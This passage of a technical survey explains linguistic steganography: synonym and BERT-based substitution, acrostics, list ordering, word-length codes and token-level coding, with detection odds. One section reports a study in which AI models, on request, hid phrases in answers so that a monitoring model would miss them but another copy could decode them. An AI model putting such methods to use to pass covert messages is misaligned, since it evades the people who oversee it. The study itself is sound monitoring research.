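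Taskiran and colleagues noted that a sender could use a language model to choose better synonyms, though they expected this to require a lot of computation. Chang and Clark's n-gram check applies a similar idea. Chang and Clark also tested whether substitution left a trace in the British National Corpus extracts by sorting the words of each text into 15 groups by frequency. After substitution, the measure for the least frequent group rose by only 1.3 percent, and that for the most frequent group barely changed. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem because the test ignores context, so it would not detect "soon subsequently dispatched" if both adverbs were equally rare.

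### Spelling and phrases

Spelling variants are the safest synonyms for preserving meaning. "Colour" and "color" are the same word, so a choice between them could carry one bit. A text with ten such words could carry ten bits if the sender mixed the spellings freely, but most writers stick to one system, so a letter containing both "colour" and "favor" looks odd. If the sender stays consistent, the first word carries one bit and the other nine carry nothing. A spell-checker set to one variety of English would erase the message in either case.

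Phrases offer more alternatives, but they are harder to replace cleanly. In Chang and Clark's example, changing "a high percentage of" to "a large number of" is grammatical but slightly alters the meaning. Phrases can also confuse the receiver. If the sender replaces "espouse" with "hook up with", the receiver can't tell whether the message is in the whole phrase or in the word "hook". The 2014 system therefore leaves out all synonyms of more than one word.

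Small grammatical changes can hide about as little information as synonyms. According to Chang and Clark, methods that switch between forms such as "The dog kissed Peter" and "Peter was kissed by the dog" had reached 0.5 to 1 bit per sentence. Deleting unnecessary adjectives, such as changing "his own money" to "his money", gives at most about 0.4.

### Candidates from a masked language model

A masked language model learns to fill in blanks. BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads the words on both sides of a blank and gives a probability for every word that might go there. In *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model*, Ueoka, Murawaki and Kurohashi (2021) replaced the dictionary and hand-written rules with such a model.

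The sender and receiver share the model and agree on which words to blank out and how to number the candidates. They might blank out every third suitable word and keep all candidates with a probability above 2 percent. For the third word of "Every small decision you make shapes your future in some way", the model's candidates might be "change", "move", "decision" and "effort", numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. To hide 01, the sender writes "move". The receiver blanks out the same word and, because the surrounding words are unchanged, gets the same four candidates in the same order. He finds "move" in second place and reads 01.

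This deals with both of Chang and Clark's problems. The probabilities take context into account, and each list of candidates is specific to one position in one sentence, so a word with several senses causes no confusion. However, a word can fit the sentence without being a synonym. In "The train leaves on Tuesday", any other day of the week fits equally well but gives the reader false information.

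In *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography*, Xiang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this method and two later ones that also use BERT. Zheng and Wu's method (2022) changes the coding. CPG-LS (2023), by Lingyun Xiang and different colleagues, uses an additional neural network to identify which words the sender can safely replace. The table gives each method's capacity and the range of accuracy that three neural-network detectors achieved against it.

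| Method | Hidden bits per word | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ueoka and colleagues | 0.247 | 60–69% |
| Zheng and Wu | 0.254 | 56–64% |
| CPG-LS | 0.108 | 51–54% |

The method of Ueoka and colleagues carries 0.247 bits per word, about five times as much as Chang and Clark's system did in the British National Corpus test. Of the methods covered here, CPG-LS responds most directly to the kind of attack that Taskiran and colleagues began. It brings the detectors' accuracy close to chance but reduces capacity by more than half. The comparison comes from researchers promoting their own newer method, and all three detectors are general-purpose. A detector built specifically against CPG-LS might do better.

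### CLstega leaves the text unchanged

The newer method, CLstega, removes the statistical trace by not editing the text at all. The sender changes the receiver's copy of BERT instead:

1. She chooses positions in an ordinary text, such as all the nouns, verbs and other content words.
2. She blanks out each word in turn and runs BERT. If its first choice is the word that was really there, the position reads as 0. Any other first choice reads as 1.
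3. She trains the model until every position gives the bit she wants. To get a 0, she trains it to put the original word first. To get a 1 where the original word already comes first, she trains it to prefer its second choice.
4. The receiver runs the retrained model on the same positions and reads the message.

Suppose BERT's first choice for "decision" in the sentence above is "change", and it predicts "future" correctly. The sentence then encodes 10. To hide 01 instead, the sender trains the model to rank "decision" first in its position and a word other than "future" first in the other. With different training, the same sentence could encode 00 or 11.

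Xiang and colleagues tested CLstega on 10,000 English sentences and recovered every bit after enough training. Using all the content words gave a capacity of 0.42 bits per word. Using every word that BERT doesn't split into fragments gave 0.95, close to the maximum of one bit per word. The three detectors scored between 49 and 51 percent, about chance, because the stegotext was identical to the cover text.

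That result raises the question of whether the message is in the text or in the model. The text is the same for every message and only the retrained model differs, so the receiver can't tell from the text alone which message the sender chose. To send a new message in the same text, the sender has to train another model and deliver its roughly 110 million parameters to the receiver. If she can do that without the warden noticing, she could send the message directly by the same route.

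She could deliver the model before the receiver sees the text, but then she must also choose the message in advance. She could instead store messages for many sentences in one model, and later send the sentence that corresponds to the message she wants. The model would then be a codebook, and the only new information in her letter would be her choice of sentence. With 1,000 prepared sentences, that is about 10 bits, however long the stored messages are.

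Xiang and colleagues describe CLstega as perfectly secure. By Cachin's definition the text is, since the divergence is zero, but the claim doesn't cover the model. A warden who intercepts the model could compare its parameters with those of the public version of BERT and see that it has been retrained. Detectors that examine only the text can't show whether he could tell this retraining from the ordinary kind.

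## Acrostics: the ALiSa system

An acrostic hides a message in letters at agreed positions, usually the first letters of lines. The receiver only has to know which letters to read, and needs no dictionary or language model. Many writers wanted readers to notice their acrostics. For example, the first letters of the 15 stanzas of the Dutch national anthem spell WILLEM VAN NASSOV.

The marked letters can also be the first letters of sentences, paragraphs or words, or the last letters of lines. Some writers use a pattern, such as every tenth letter. In his sonnet "An Enigma" (1848), Edgar Allan Poe hid the name Sarah Anna Lewis in the first letter of the first line, the second letter of the second line and so on.

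### Capacity and rare letters

Each marked letter in an acrostic carries at most log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. An acrostic with one marked letter per 12-word line therefore carries at most 0.39 bits per word, while the love letter, with its 20-word sentences, carries at most 0.24. Marking every word raises the maximum to 4.7 bits per word, but the message then determines the first letter of every word.

Rare letters strain the prose. Suppose that 16 percent of a model's sentences start with T, 1 percent with K and 0.05 percent with X. A program that generates sentences until one starts with the right letter will need about 6 attempts for T, 100 for K and 2,000 for X. It could instead block every token that starts with another letter, but then the model may open with "Keen" or "Kindly" where no writer would. (Researchers have also tested whether current models can produce given initials when simply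 asked.)

The sender can avoid this by letting groups of letters stand for bits. Roughly half of English words begin with a letter from A to M, so a sentence that starts with one of these letters can mean 0 and any other sentence can mean 1. Each bit then takes about two attempts, and no sentence has to start with a particular letter. This reduces capacity to one bit per sentence, or 0.05 bits per word. The word NIGHT takes 5 sentences as a plain acrostic, but 25 sentences, or about 500 words, when each letter is encoded as five bits.

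### ALiSa fixes some words and fills in the rest

*ALiSa* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "acrostic linguistic steganography", hides whole words instead of letters. It aims to help a receiver who is under surveillance and would look suspicious running a shared model to decode messages. Yi's master's thesis at Shanghai University, *Research on Generative Linguistic Steganography and Its Detection* (2022), describes what appears to be the same method and gives test results.

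The method uses BERT, the model that fills in blanks:

1. The sender and receiver agree on positions, such as the third and seventh words of a sentence.
2. The sender chooses a sentence length, puts "good" in third place and "job" in seventh, and leaves every other place blank.
3. BERT computes the probability of every word for the first blank. The program keeps the 20 most probable words, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one at random. It then moves on to the next blank.
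4. Once the sentence is full, the program goes through it again. It blanks out each word that BERT supplied, one at a time, and draws a new one to suit the current neighbours. It never touches "good" or "job".
5. After a set number of rounds, the sender has a sentence such as "it is good to have a job in Shanghai". The receiver reads the third and seventh words.

The repeated redrawing is called Gibbs sampling. Statisticians use it when they can't easily draw a whole combination of values at once but can draw any one value given all the others. They start with an arbitrary combination and redraw each value in turn. After enough rounds, the combinations appear in nearly the right proportions.

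ALiSa needs these rounds because BERT was trained to fill in about 15 percent of the words in a text, and here it has to supply nearly all of them. When Yi fixed "come" in fourth place and "on" in tenth and filled all the blanks in a single step, the result was mostly stray punctuation. With the same two words fixed, Gibbs sampling produced "a woman had come in, her eyes fixed on the closed doorframe" (the comma counts as a position).

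The thesis tests one to four hidden words per sentence. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so each hidden word carries at most about 15 bits. Two hidden words in that 12-word sentence give at most about 2.5 bits per word of text, about ten times the capacity of the love letter.

Yi took 10,000 sentences from a collection of books, kept one to four words of each in place and used BERT to replace the rest. The tests used GPT-2 to measure the new sentences' perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. They also measured how well two detectors could distinguish the new sentences from the originals. One detector used a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads text word by word, and the other used BERT.

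| Hidden words per sentence | Perplexity (originals: 208) | Accuracy of recurrent detector | Accuracy of BERT detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 209 | 81% | 91% |
| 3 | 211 | 75% | 86% |
| 4 | 213 | 71% | 81% |

The sentences were as predictable as real ones on average, but the detectors still recognised most of them. More predictable text was even easier to detect. When the program always chose BERT's most probable word, perplexity with one hidden word fell to 126 and the BERT detector's accuracy rose to 99 percent.

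Oddly, sentences with more hidden words were harder to detect. Yi's explanation is that the hidden words came from a real sentence, so the more of them there were, the more of the text was natural. The test therefore makes the method look harder to detect than it would be in real use. A sender with her own message would have to hide words that don't already belong together, and it would be harder for BERT to fit text around them.

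Yi also tested two methods that hide bits in every token written by GPT, an early OpenAI model of similar size to BERT. The BERT detector scored 89 percent against both, compared with 81 percent against ALiSa with four hidden words. ALiSa's result was respectable for 2022, but a warden who is right about four times out of five on single sentences will soon catch anyone who sends many. ALiSa has no proof of security, and Yan and colleagues describe a shift in the field since then towards methods that have one.

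The message is also unencrypted. The doorframe sentence has 14 positions, counting punctuation, so there are only 91 ways to choose two of them. If the sender uses the same two positions throughout a letter, a warden who suspects ALiSa can try all 91 pairs and see which one produces a message.

### EmbedderLLM hides encrypted characters

*An LLM Framework For Cryptography Over Chat Channels* (Gligoroski, Raikwar and Jha, 2025) presents EmbedderLLM, a system that encrypts a message before hiding it in text. It is designed for places where governments restrict or monitor encrypted communication. According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI chatbots can hide secret messages invisible to surveillance*, the model chooses words so that the characters of the encrypted message fall at precise intervals. If a character doesn't fit naturally, the program goes back and tries other words.

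Suppose the encrypted message is "yrl" and the key puts its letters at characters 5, 12 and 21, counting spaces. The model writes "See you there", which has a y at character 5 and an r at character 12. If it continues with "tomorrow", character 21 is an o, so the program deletes the word and tries again. "See you there after lunch" has an l at character 21. The receiver uses the key to find the three letters and then decrypts them.

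The receiver only counts characters, so the two sides don't need the same model. Gligoroski and colleagues list this as an advantage in their abstract, which Narayanan (2025) circulated in *AI+ Security*. Live Science's *Scientists use AI to encrypt secret messages* identifies the initial exchange of a secret password as the system's biggest weakness. The system also has a public-key version, in which only the receiver holds a private key.

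EmbedderLLM is much less visible than a plain acrostic, because even a warden who picked out characters 5, 12 and 21 would see only "yrl". But encryption doesn't make the surrounding prose natural, because an encrypted message using the whole alphabet would need q, x and z as often as e. The researchers seem to have considered this, because one of their charts shows the 16 most common characters in English, including the space. An alphabet of 16 would carry exactly 4 bits per character and avoid the rarest letters.

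Gligoroski and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the text is indistinguishable from human-like chat, and The Brighter Side of News calls it undetectable. Neither news article reports a test against a detector. ALiSa's results are a reason for caution, since its sentences also looked fluent by the usual measure.

### The Schwarzenegger veto letter

A warden who finds a word in the first letters of a text's sentences has to decide whether somebody put it there. If all 26 letters were equally likely to start a sentence, the chance that five given sentences spell NIGHT would be 1 in 26⁵, or about 1 in 12 million.

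In October 2009 Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, vetoed a bill by the state legislator Tom Ammiano. The first letters of the third to ninth lines of his veto message spelled "Fuck You", with a paragraph break between the two words. Chance's *Null and Vetoed* recounts that the governor's office called it "a wild coincidence". Language Log's *The Gubernator's acrostic mischief* quotes the governor's spokesman, Aaron McLear, who suggested that such things were bound to happen with so many vetoes.

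If all 26 letters were equally likely in each position, the chance of a given seven-letter sequence would be 1 in 8 billion. The Wall Street Journal's *Cracking the Code* reports that the mathematician Edward Lewand put the chance at 1 in 180 billion and the scientist Dave Thomas put it at 1 in 500 billion, both based on how often English words start with each letter. Of the seven letters, K is the rarest at the start of a word, and it came from the phrase "kicks the can down the alley".

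The answer depends heavily on what counts as chance. The statistician Philip Stark made six calculations, ranging from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 487 billion, which Gelman discussed in *Null and vetoed* (2009). The highest probability, 1 in 2,520, matches the number of ways to arrange these seven letters, two of which are the same (7!/2). In that calculation, the letters are fixed and only their order is random. Gelman didn't think it made much sense.

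The useful figure is the chance of something similar happening, not the chance of this exact phrase. A physicist's blog post, *What Arnold Schwarzenegger and the microwave background have in common* (2009), compares the situation to a lottery, where any particular person is very unlikely to win but nobody is surprised when someone does. Suppose 1,000 different seven-letter insults would have caused the same stir, and the governor had sent 1,000 such messages. If all letters were equally likely, the chance of at least one insult would still be only about 1 in 8,000. McLear's point about the number of vetoes is valid, but it falls far short of making coincidence a good explanation.

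### Searching for hidden words

A warden who doesn't know what he is looking for has a harder task, because every extra word or position he checks adds a chance of an accidental match. The table assumes that he reads innocent letters of 25 sentences, that all first letters are equally likely and that his dictionary has 5,000 five-letter words.

| What the warden looks for | Chance of an accidental match | False alarms in 1,000 letters |
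|---|---|---|
| NIGHT, starting at the first sentence | 1 in 12 million | 0.00008 |
| NIGHT, starting at any sentence | 1 in 570,000 | 0.002 |
| Any five-letter word, starting at any sentence | 1 in 113 | 9 |
| The same, with ten ways of reading the text | about 1 in 11 | about 88 |

The ten ways might include reading last letters, reading backwards and skipping every other sentence. Short words produce even more accidental matches. With 1,000 three-letter words in his dictionary, the warden should expect about 1.3 accidental matches in each text he checks, even if he reads only the first letters in order. A single short word is therefore weak evidence of a hidden message, while a long phrase or a word that fits the circumstances is stronger evidence.

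Encrypting the letters defeats this kind of search. If Alice and Bob share the random numbers 16, 23, 1, 11 and 4, she can move each letter of NIGHT forward that many places in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The first letters of her sentences then spell DFHSX, and Bob moves them back to recover NIGHT. The warden will find dictionary words no more often than they would appear by chance.

The warden can still count how often each letter starts a sentence. Encryption makes all 26 letters equally common, so about 12 of every 100 sentences would start with Q, X or Z. Combining encryption with two groups of letters, A to M and N to Z, mostly solves this problem. The encrypted bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so about half the sentences start with a letter from A to M, as they would in normal text. If 60 percent of the writer's sentences normally start with those letters, the mismatch is the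 same as in Cachin's one-bit scheme for the weather sentence, and a warden who checks enough sentences could detect it.

### Which edits break the message

Acrostics consist of ordinary letters, so they survive copying and the removal of invisible characters. A message in the first letters of sentences also survives light editing inside the sentences, which would destroy many messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. It doesn't survive changes to the order or number of sentences. Merging two sentences loses a letter, and moving the last sentence to the front turns NIGHT into TNIGH. A full rewrite replaces all the sentence openings.

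Line acrostics are more fragile because they depend on the layout. In a narrower window, different words would start the lines of Schwarzenegger's message and the insult would disappear.

Counting words or characters is even more fragile. Removing the comma from ALiSa's doorframe sentence moves "on" from tenth to ninth place, so the receiver reads "come the" instead of "come on". The error stops at the end of the sentence if the count restarts there. In the EmbedderLLM example, adding a comma after "See you" shifts every later character, so the receiver reads a y, an e and a space instead of "yrl".

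## Item order, sentence counts and word lengths: a test of 7,200 answers

A list can carry a message in the order of its items, whatever the items are. Five items can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, because there are five choices for the first place, four for the second and so on. A list of n items has n! orders (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). If every order looks equally normal, the list can hide log₂(n!) bits, which is 6.9 bits for five items and 21.8 bits for ten.

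### Turning a number into an order

The sender and receiver need a baseline order that both know, such as alphabetical order. The sender turns her message into a number and writes it in the factorial number system, where the places are worth 0!, 1!, 2!, 3! and so on instead of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. To hide 17 in the order of A, B, C and D, she starts with the largest place:

17 = 2 × 3! + 2 × 2! + 1 × 1! + 0 × 0! = 12 + 4 + 1 + 0

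Each digit is the number of remaining items to skip before taking the next one.

| Digit | Items left | Item taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D | C |
| 2 | A, B, D | D |
| 1 | A, B | B |
| 0 | A | A |

She writes C, D, B, A. For each item, the receiver counts how many of the items after it in her list come before it in the baseline order. The counts are two for C, two for D, one for B and none for A, so he calculates (2 × 6) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) + 0 = 17. The order of four items can encode any number from 0 to 23.

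Montañez (2021), in *Permutation Encoding for Text Steganography*, illustrates the method with a fictional gang boss in prison, who uses a list of 15 gangster films to tell somebody outside to "bury him". Treating the 26 letters and the space as base-27 digits turns the message into the number 128,738,347,489. Decoding the list against alphabetical order gives the same number. "American Gangster" is at the top, and only "A Bronx Tale" comes before it alphabetically, so its digit is 1 and contributes 14!, or about 87 billion. "Scarface" is last, eleven places below "The Godfather III", and a film fan might find that ranking suspicious.

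A warden who knows the method can decode the list as easily as the receiver. Montañez therefore suggests using a secret baseline order as the key. For a single list, a random secret order is as secure as a one-time pad. Each possible baseline gives a different number, so a warden who tries them all will find every message the list could carry and can't tell which one was sent. If the sender reuses the order, the warden can compare lists.

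Montañez traces the idea to *Steganographic Communication in Ordered Channels*, in which Chakinala, Kumarasubramanian and colleagues studied messages hidden in the order of network packets. CodeProject's *Steganography 14* (2005), a simpler program for shopping lists and web pages, hides n − 1 bits in n items. For ten items that is 9 bits, less than half of what the factorial system can hide.

### Lists with an expected order

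Many lists of n items have fewer than n! usable orders. The order of recipe steps, a chronological list of kings or an alphabetical index can't hide any bits, because readers expect one order and would notice any other. A ranking by importance may allow some reordering. If five of ten tips clearly matter more and have to come first, the sender can still shuffle each half, which gives 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders, or 13.8 bits instead of the 21.8 bits from shuffling all ten freely.

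Even a pair can have a usual order, as in "bread and butter". *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the orders that language models prefer for such pairs with counts from web text in eight languages. If a model writes a pair in the usual order 95 percent of the time, the choice has 0.29 bits of entropy, compared with one bit if both orders were equally likely.

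A message hidden in the order of items can be detected even when that order stays close to the expected one. *On the Distinguishability of Distance-Bounded Permutations in Ordered Channels* (2008) examines network schemes that move packets only a short distance in the sequence, to limit delays, and finds the resulting orders highly anomalous. The same probably applies to text, since a list of names in alphabetical order except for two swaps looks like a mistake.

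Listega, a system by Desoky, hides a message in the choice of items on a list. *List Steganography Based on Syllable Patterns*, by Martin and Barmawi, reproduces an example in which the word "Stop" becomes 32 bits, which the program cuts into eight groups of four. A table assigns one or two initial letters to each group, and the program picks a book title starting with one of those letters from a large database. The first group, 0101, allows G or W, so the list opens with "Warrior Heir". The sixth, 1111, allows only Q, and the program picks "Q is for Quarry". With a smaller database, it might find no title starting with Q, and the embedding would fail.

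Eight titles carry 32 bits this way, about twice the 15.3 bits their order alone could carry. But the sender can't choose the titles freely, and she can't sort them either, because the receiver reads the groups in sequence.

Martin and Barmawi use the birthday list of a company with about 17,500 employees. The pattern of vowels and consonants in the first two syllables of each name stands for a letter, so "Budi" stands for A. They say this roughly doubles Listega's capacity, but most of the gain comes from a smaller alphabet. Listega uses 8 bits per character, while 26 letters and a space need only 4.75. Martin and Barmawi also keep the other names on the list, which is more useful because colleagues would notice if people with a birthday that month were missing.

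### Counting sentences and letters

In prose without lists, a sender can hide bits in the number of sentences per paragraph. She can agree with the receiver that an even number means 0 and an odd number means 1. About half of her paragraphs will already have the right number, and in the others she has to add, split or merge one sentence. If she uses the remainder after division by 4, each paragraph carries two bits. Six sentences, for example, leave a remainder of 2, which is 10 in binary. This doubles the capacity but raises the average change from half a sentence to one sentence per paragraph. Some paragraphs have to gain or lose two sentences, which is a large change in a paragraph of four.

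Word lengths can hold a much longer message. A word with an even number of letters stands for 0, and a word with an odd number stands for 1. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, a study by Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote an answer that begins "That old union was soon made the first". The word lengths are 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5, which give 01110011, the standard code for the letter "s". The answer's 96 words encode "serene lakes".

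The table compares the methods, assuming list items of ten words and paragraphs of four 20-word sentences.

| Feature | Hidden bits | Bits per word | Text needed for "serene lakes" (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of ten items | 21.8 per list | 0.22 | one list of 28 items |
| Odd or even number of sentences | 1 per paragraph | 0.0125 | 96 paragraphs |
| Number of sentences, modulo 4 | 2 per paragraph | 0.025 | 48 paragraphs |
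| Odd or even word length | 1 per word | 1 | 96 words |

Reordering a list whose order doesn't matter leaves the prose intact, and an occasional extra sentence is easy to write. Encoding a message in word lengths makes the prose worse because it constrains every word. Gemini wrote phrases such as "huge gains via huge news deals made now with few bad weeks". All 96 words in its text have between three and six letters, so it contains no "a", "of", "to" or "in". About a fifth of the words in ordinary English have one or two letters. If each word independently had that chance of being so short, only about one 96-word text in 2 billion would contain none.

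A word list has no sentences that could look strange. *Text Steganographic Approaches* (2013) describes a scheme that hides each character in both the length and the first letter of a word. The letter "h" has the character code 104. The middle digit, 0, gives a length of ten letters, and the sum of the digits, 5, gives the fifth letter of the alphabet, so "experiment" can encode "h". Adding "friendship" and "grandfather" spells "his". The sender also has to deliver a key file separately, with the first digit of every code. Every lowercase letter needs a word of nine to twelve letters, so the list would contain no short words.

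### What three models wrote when asked

Tailor and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested three smaller models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They gave each model an ordinary user question, a private phrase of up to 20 characters and an encoding rule. The model had to answer the question so that a monitor would see nothing unusual but another copy of the model could recover the phrase. The researchers tested six rules and collected 400 answers for each model and rule, 7,200 in total.

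Earlier studies usually counted a success when the second copy, acting as the reader, returned the right phrase. A failure could mean either that the writer hadn't hidden the phrase or that the reader hadn't found it. Tailor and colleagues added a checker, an ordinary program that looks for the phrase using fixed procedures. The checker is given the phrase in advance, so it can confirm that a message is present, but a warden couldn't use it to discover an unknown message.

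Two of the rules were acrostics. One required the letters of the phrase to begin successive sentences, and the other, the alternating rule, required them to begin every other sentence. The table shows how many of 400 answers had every letter in the right place.

| Model | Successive sentences | Alternating sentences | Too short for the alternating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 374 | 338 | 28 |
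| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 262 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 210 | 17 | 337 |

GPT-5.4 mini failed the alternating rule mainly because it wrote too few sentences. Spelling the 11 letters of "serene lakes" takes 11 sentences when every sentence carries a letter, but 21 when only every other sentence does. Under the simpler rule, which uses every sentence, the model put 78 percent of the letters in the right place on average, so many of its failures were near misses.

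In 294 of the 2,400 acrostic answers, the second copy returned the right phrase even though some letters were wrong or missing, presumably by guessing, as Bob did with NIGT. In 59 others, every letter was in place but the second copy still failed to return the phrase.

The remaining rules specified how to convert the phrase but not where to put the result. They called for binary, hexadecimal, Base64 (which writes data in 64 letters, digits and symbols) or a fixed swap of each letter for another. The binary rule, for instance, contained no instruction about word lengths. While reading the answers, the researchers noticed patterns in word lengths and initial letters that the rules had not prescribed, and then extended the checker to recognise them. It found the phrase in such patterns in 706 answers, 675 of them written by Gemini. As a control, they had it search 1,500 answers for unrelated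 phrases, and it found none.

The checker can still find only the patterns that somebody has programmed into it. In 946 cases, the second copy returned the right phrase although the checker found no pattern and the phrase didn't appear openly. Some of these answers may contain patterns that nobody has identified, and others may contain partial messages that the second copy completed. The study also provides little evidence about whether models would hide messages unprompted, since the researchers asked for every message.

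### Reading the message back

The checker found 158 answers that encoded the phrase in odd and even word lengths. Gemini wrote 153 of them and GPT-5.4 mini wrote five. All three models then tried to decode the same 158 texts, given only the fact that the rule was binary. Gemini recovered the phrase from 157 texts, GPT-5.4 mini from 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from one.

The main obstacle was counting letters. In a follow-up with 12 of these texts, the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which words to use and how to turn their lengths into bits, but neither model produced the correct string of bits for any text. When the researchers supplied the bits, GPT-5.4 mini decoded all 12 strings correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 decoded 11. The models may have struggled because they read tokens rather than letters. A receiver could use a short program to count the letters correctly.

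Gemini's high score doesn't mean that it read every letter. Tailor and colleagues edited answers so that the hidden phrase changed by one character, and confirmed the change with the checker. Gemini still returned the old phrase in 44 of 58 cases, the new one in four and something else in ten. When the text spelled "meeia molds us", Gemini answered "media molds us". It followed the change from "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", a phrase that also makes sense. When the researchers replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new phrase in 48 of 49 cases.

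Gemini probably corrects what looks like a spelling mistake, although the experiment can't show at which step. Such corrections help if a warden has damaged a message in plain English. They would ruin a password or a bank account number, and they can't repair an encrypted message, which has no spelling to correct.

### Suspicion, sorting and rewording

Tailor and colleagues also had a monitoring model rate answers for suspiciousness from 0 to 10. They gave it the question and the answer but not the rule or the phrase. They then compared the scores for Gemini's answers under the binary rule with those for its normal answers to the same set of questions. Answers with the phrase hidden in word lengths got the higher score in 98 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half. When Gemini used initials from A to M for one bit and N to Z for the other, the figure was 72 percent.

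In a second test, the monitor rated normal answers as more suspicious than sentence acrostics in 78 percent of comparisons for GPT-5.4 mini and 67 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The normal answers responded to different questions than the acrostics did, which may account for part of the gap. GPT-5.4 mini's answers under the alternating rule also received low suspicion scores, but only 18 of those 400 answers contained the complete phrase, so most contained little for the monitor to detect.

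A warden can sort a list alphabetically to remove any message hidden in its order, even without detecting the message. This erases every bit and leaves the items intact, though it would spoil a ranking or a recipe. A smaller change may be enough, such as swapping the first two films on the gang boss's list, which turns the message into "blvtubjfc" because the first places count the most. Swapping the last two gives "aury him", which the receiver can still guess.

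Merging two sentences changes whether a paragraph's sentence count is odd or even, which flips that paragraph's bit but no others. With word lengths, replacing a word flips at most one bit, but deleting a word shifts all the bits after it. For example, deleting "old" from Gemini's opening words makes them decode to "f" instead of "s". Rewording a whole answer changes nearly all the word lengths and many of the sentence counts, but may leave the order of a list unchanged.

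Software can apply such changes routinely. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, treats an output's length and the choice between legitimate orderings as hidden channels. It proposes using fixed templates and padding outputs to a standard size, which would reduce but not eliminate these channels.

Detection is harder than removal because a single answer gives the warden little evidence. Any free list has some order, and any paragraph has an odd or even number of sentences. If a hidden message lowers the share of odd paragraphs from 60 to 50 percent, the mismatch is the same as in the one-bit weather scheme. By Cachin's bound, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer and judges each answer separately must miss at least 90 percent of five-paragraph answers that carry a message.

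## Arithmetic coding of token choices: Ziegler, Deng and Rush

When Tailor and colleagues tested acrostics and word lengths, each model had to work out how to fit a phrase into its answer. A sender who controls the software that runs the model can avoid this. The software normally uses random numbers to pick tokens, and she can replace those numbers with the bits of her encrypted message, which also look random. How closely the text matches the model's normal output depends on the coding method that maps bits to tokens.

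### Fixed blocks of bits

The simplest code gives every token the same number of bits. Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki used it with a recurrent neural network in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs* (2017). The sender and receiver share a key, which is a random division of the vocabulary into bins. With four bins, each stands for two bits. Suppose "am" is in bin 00, "attaching" in 01, "I" and "an" in 10, and "NDA" in 11. To hide 10 00 01 10 11, the program picks the most probable word from each of these bins in turn, which can produce "I am attaching an NDA".

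The receiver needs only the key to look up each word's bin and never runs the model, so he loses at most two bits if somebody replaces one word.

Fang and colleagues trained their network on 600,000 tweets. With four bins, the system hid 32 bits in an average tweet of 16 words, while the best earlier system for Twitter hid 2.8 bits per tweet. But the quality of the text fell quickly, with perplexity rising from 135 without a message to 381 with four bins and 833 with eight. Adding the ten most common tokens to every bin improved the text. These tokens carry no hidden bits, so the program keeps choosing from the same bin until it picks a token that does. With four bins, this lowered perplexity to 278 but also reduced capacity to 1.17 bits per word. Some tweets were still strange, such as one that included "i need to make my specs jump surprisingly".

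The bins are a problem because they ignore the context. In the weather sentence, the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "wet" 0.1. Suppose the program draws words within each bin in proportion to these probabilities. If the key puts "sunny" in one bin and the other two words in the second, the result is Cachin's one-bit scheme, with a KL divergence of 0.029 bits. If the key puts "sunny" and "cold" together, "wet" appears half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and the divergence is 0.53 bits.

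Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, give a formula for this version of the scheme:

D = k − H(B)

Here k is the number of bits per token and H(B) is the entropy of the choice between bins under the model's probabilities. For the second key, D = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. Dai and Cai measured an average divergence of 0.7 bits per token with eight bins and the smallest version of GPT-2.

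### Huffman codes

*RNN-Stega* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed bins with a Huffman code, which the program rebuilds for each token by repeatedly merging the two least probable options. In the weather sentence, it first merges "wet" and "cold" into a group with a probability of 0.4, then merges that group with "sunny". This gives "sunny" the code 0, "cold" 10 and "wet" 11. The program reads bits from the message until they match a code, then writes the word with that code.

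A random message starts with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time and with 11 a quarter of the time, so the three words appear with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. They carry 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits on average, which is more than the 1.30 bits of entropy in the model's distribution. The extra capacity comes from writing "wet" too often. In 100 such sentences, a warden would find about 25 with "wet" instead of 10. The divergence is 0.10 bits per sentence, so it exceeds 10 bits after 100 sentences. Cachin's bound then puts the warden's minimum chance of missing the messages below 0.1 percent.

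A Huffman code matches the model exactly only if every probability is a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. It does worst when one token is nearly certain. After "It is on top", GPT-2 gives "of" a very high probability, but a Huffman code can't give any token a probability above one half unless that token is the only option. Dai and Cai found an average divergence of 0.12 bits per token. Many tokens had almost no divergence, and a second cluster was near the maximum of 1 bit.

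This was still a large improvement on blocks. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Linguistic Steganography*, compared the two codes on text in the style of film reviews. The best of four detectors scored 83 percent against blocks and 56 percent against Huffman codes. They don't report the number of hidden bits per word, so different capacities could explain part of the gap.

### Arithmetic coding step by step

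Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, used arithmetic coding, a compression method from the 1970s. Compression turns a text into a string of bits. They ran the method in reverse, so that a string of bits becomes a text:

1. Read the message as a binary fraction. The bits 1011 stand for 1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875.
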